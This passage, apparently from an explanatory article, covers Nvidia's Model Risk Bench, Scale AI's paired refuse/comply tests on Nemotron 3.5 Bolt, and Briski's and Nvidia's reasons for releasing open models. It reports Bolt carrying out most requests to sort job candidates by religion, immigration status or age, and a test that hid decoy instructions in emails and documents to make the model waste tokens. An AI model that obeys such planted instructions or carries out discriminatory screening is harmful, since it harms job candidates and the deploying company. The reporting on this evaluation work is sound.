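The December announcement also included Model Risk Bench, a set of risk categories and tests for companies that use open models. A company can test a model for weaknesses, train it to behave better and then repeat the tests. The project grew out of joint work with Microsoft. *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) introduced the two companies' white paper on the subject in October.

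Nvidia called the bench new in December, but *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026), by contributor Scale AI, dates its release to October, alongside the white paper. Nvidia presumably relaunched it with more partners. One of them is Goodfire, which is developing tools that look for signs of harmful intent in a model's internal activity, according to 凤凰网's *助力AI管控：英伟达推出Model Risk Bench模型风险评估套件* (2026).

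Scale AI, which sells data and post-training services, wrote tests for some of the risks and ran them on Nemotron models. It paired each request a model should refuse with a similar one it should carry out, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise look perfectly safe. In one test, it asked Nemotron 3.5 Bolt to sort job candidates by religion, immigration status or age. The version Nvidia released refused only 8% of these requests. After post-training, Bolt refused 59% and still completed 99.8% of the lawful hiring tasks.

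That is a big improvement for a small amount of training, but the adapted model still complied with about four in ten improper requests. The original result also shows the risk of installing an open model without testing it. In another test, which hid decoy instructions in emails and other documents to make the model waste tokens, Bolt's resistance rose from 47% to 93%.

Briski was the executive Nvidia quoted in the release that included Model Risk Bench. Her quote is about open models in general, and neither Nvidia nor its partners have named her as the project's head.

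### Her case for open models

Briski's main argument for open models is that they give developers control. In the December release she said that they let developers build with their own data and adapt the technology to their needs. A hospital or bank can keep the model and its records on its own machines and decide when to change versions. She argued for the coalition on the basis of cost, calling the training of a frontier model "a major investment most organizations can't make alone".

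凤凰网 quotes her as also saying in Washington that open models are vital for the United States to keep its lead. The Chinese text of the release in e-works omits that sentence, as well as the phrase about American technology leadership that opens Nvidia's English version. Nvidia seems to have kept this political argument for an American audience.

Free models also help Nvidia sell GPUs. Catanzaro told Interconnects that Nemotron was "actually a business decision", not charity. When Nvidia released Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, *Nvidia Unveils New Open-Source AI Model* (International Business Times, 2026) reported Jensen Huang's view that free AI increases demand for chips.

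Customers can benefit from a free model, as Briski says, even if Nvidia gains too. But so far most have chosen closed models. SiliconANGLE cited MIT research which found that open models accounted for only about 20% of use, even though they cost 87% less to run on average. Many customers evidently still think the quality or convenience of a closed model is worth the higher price.
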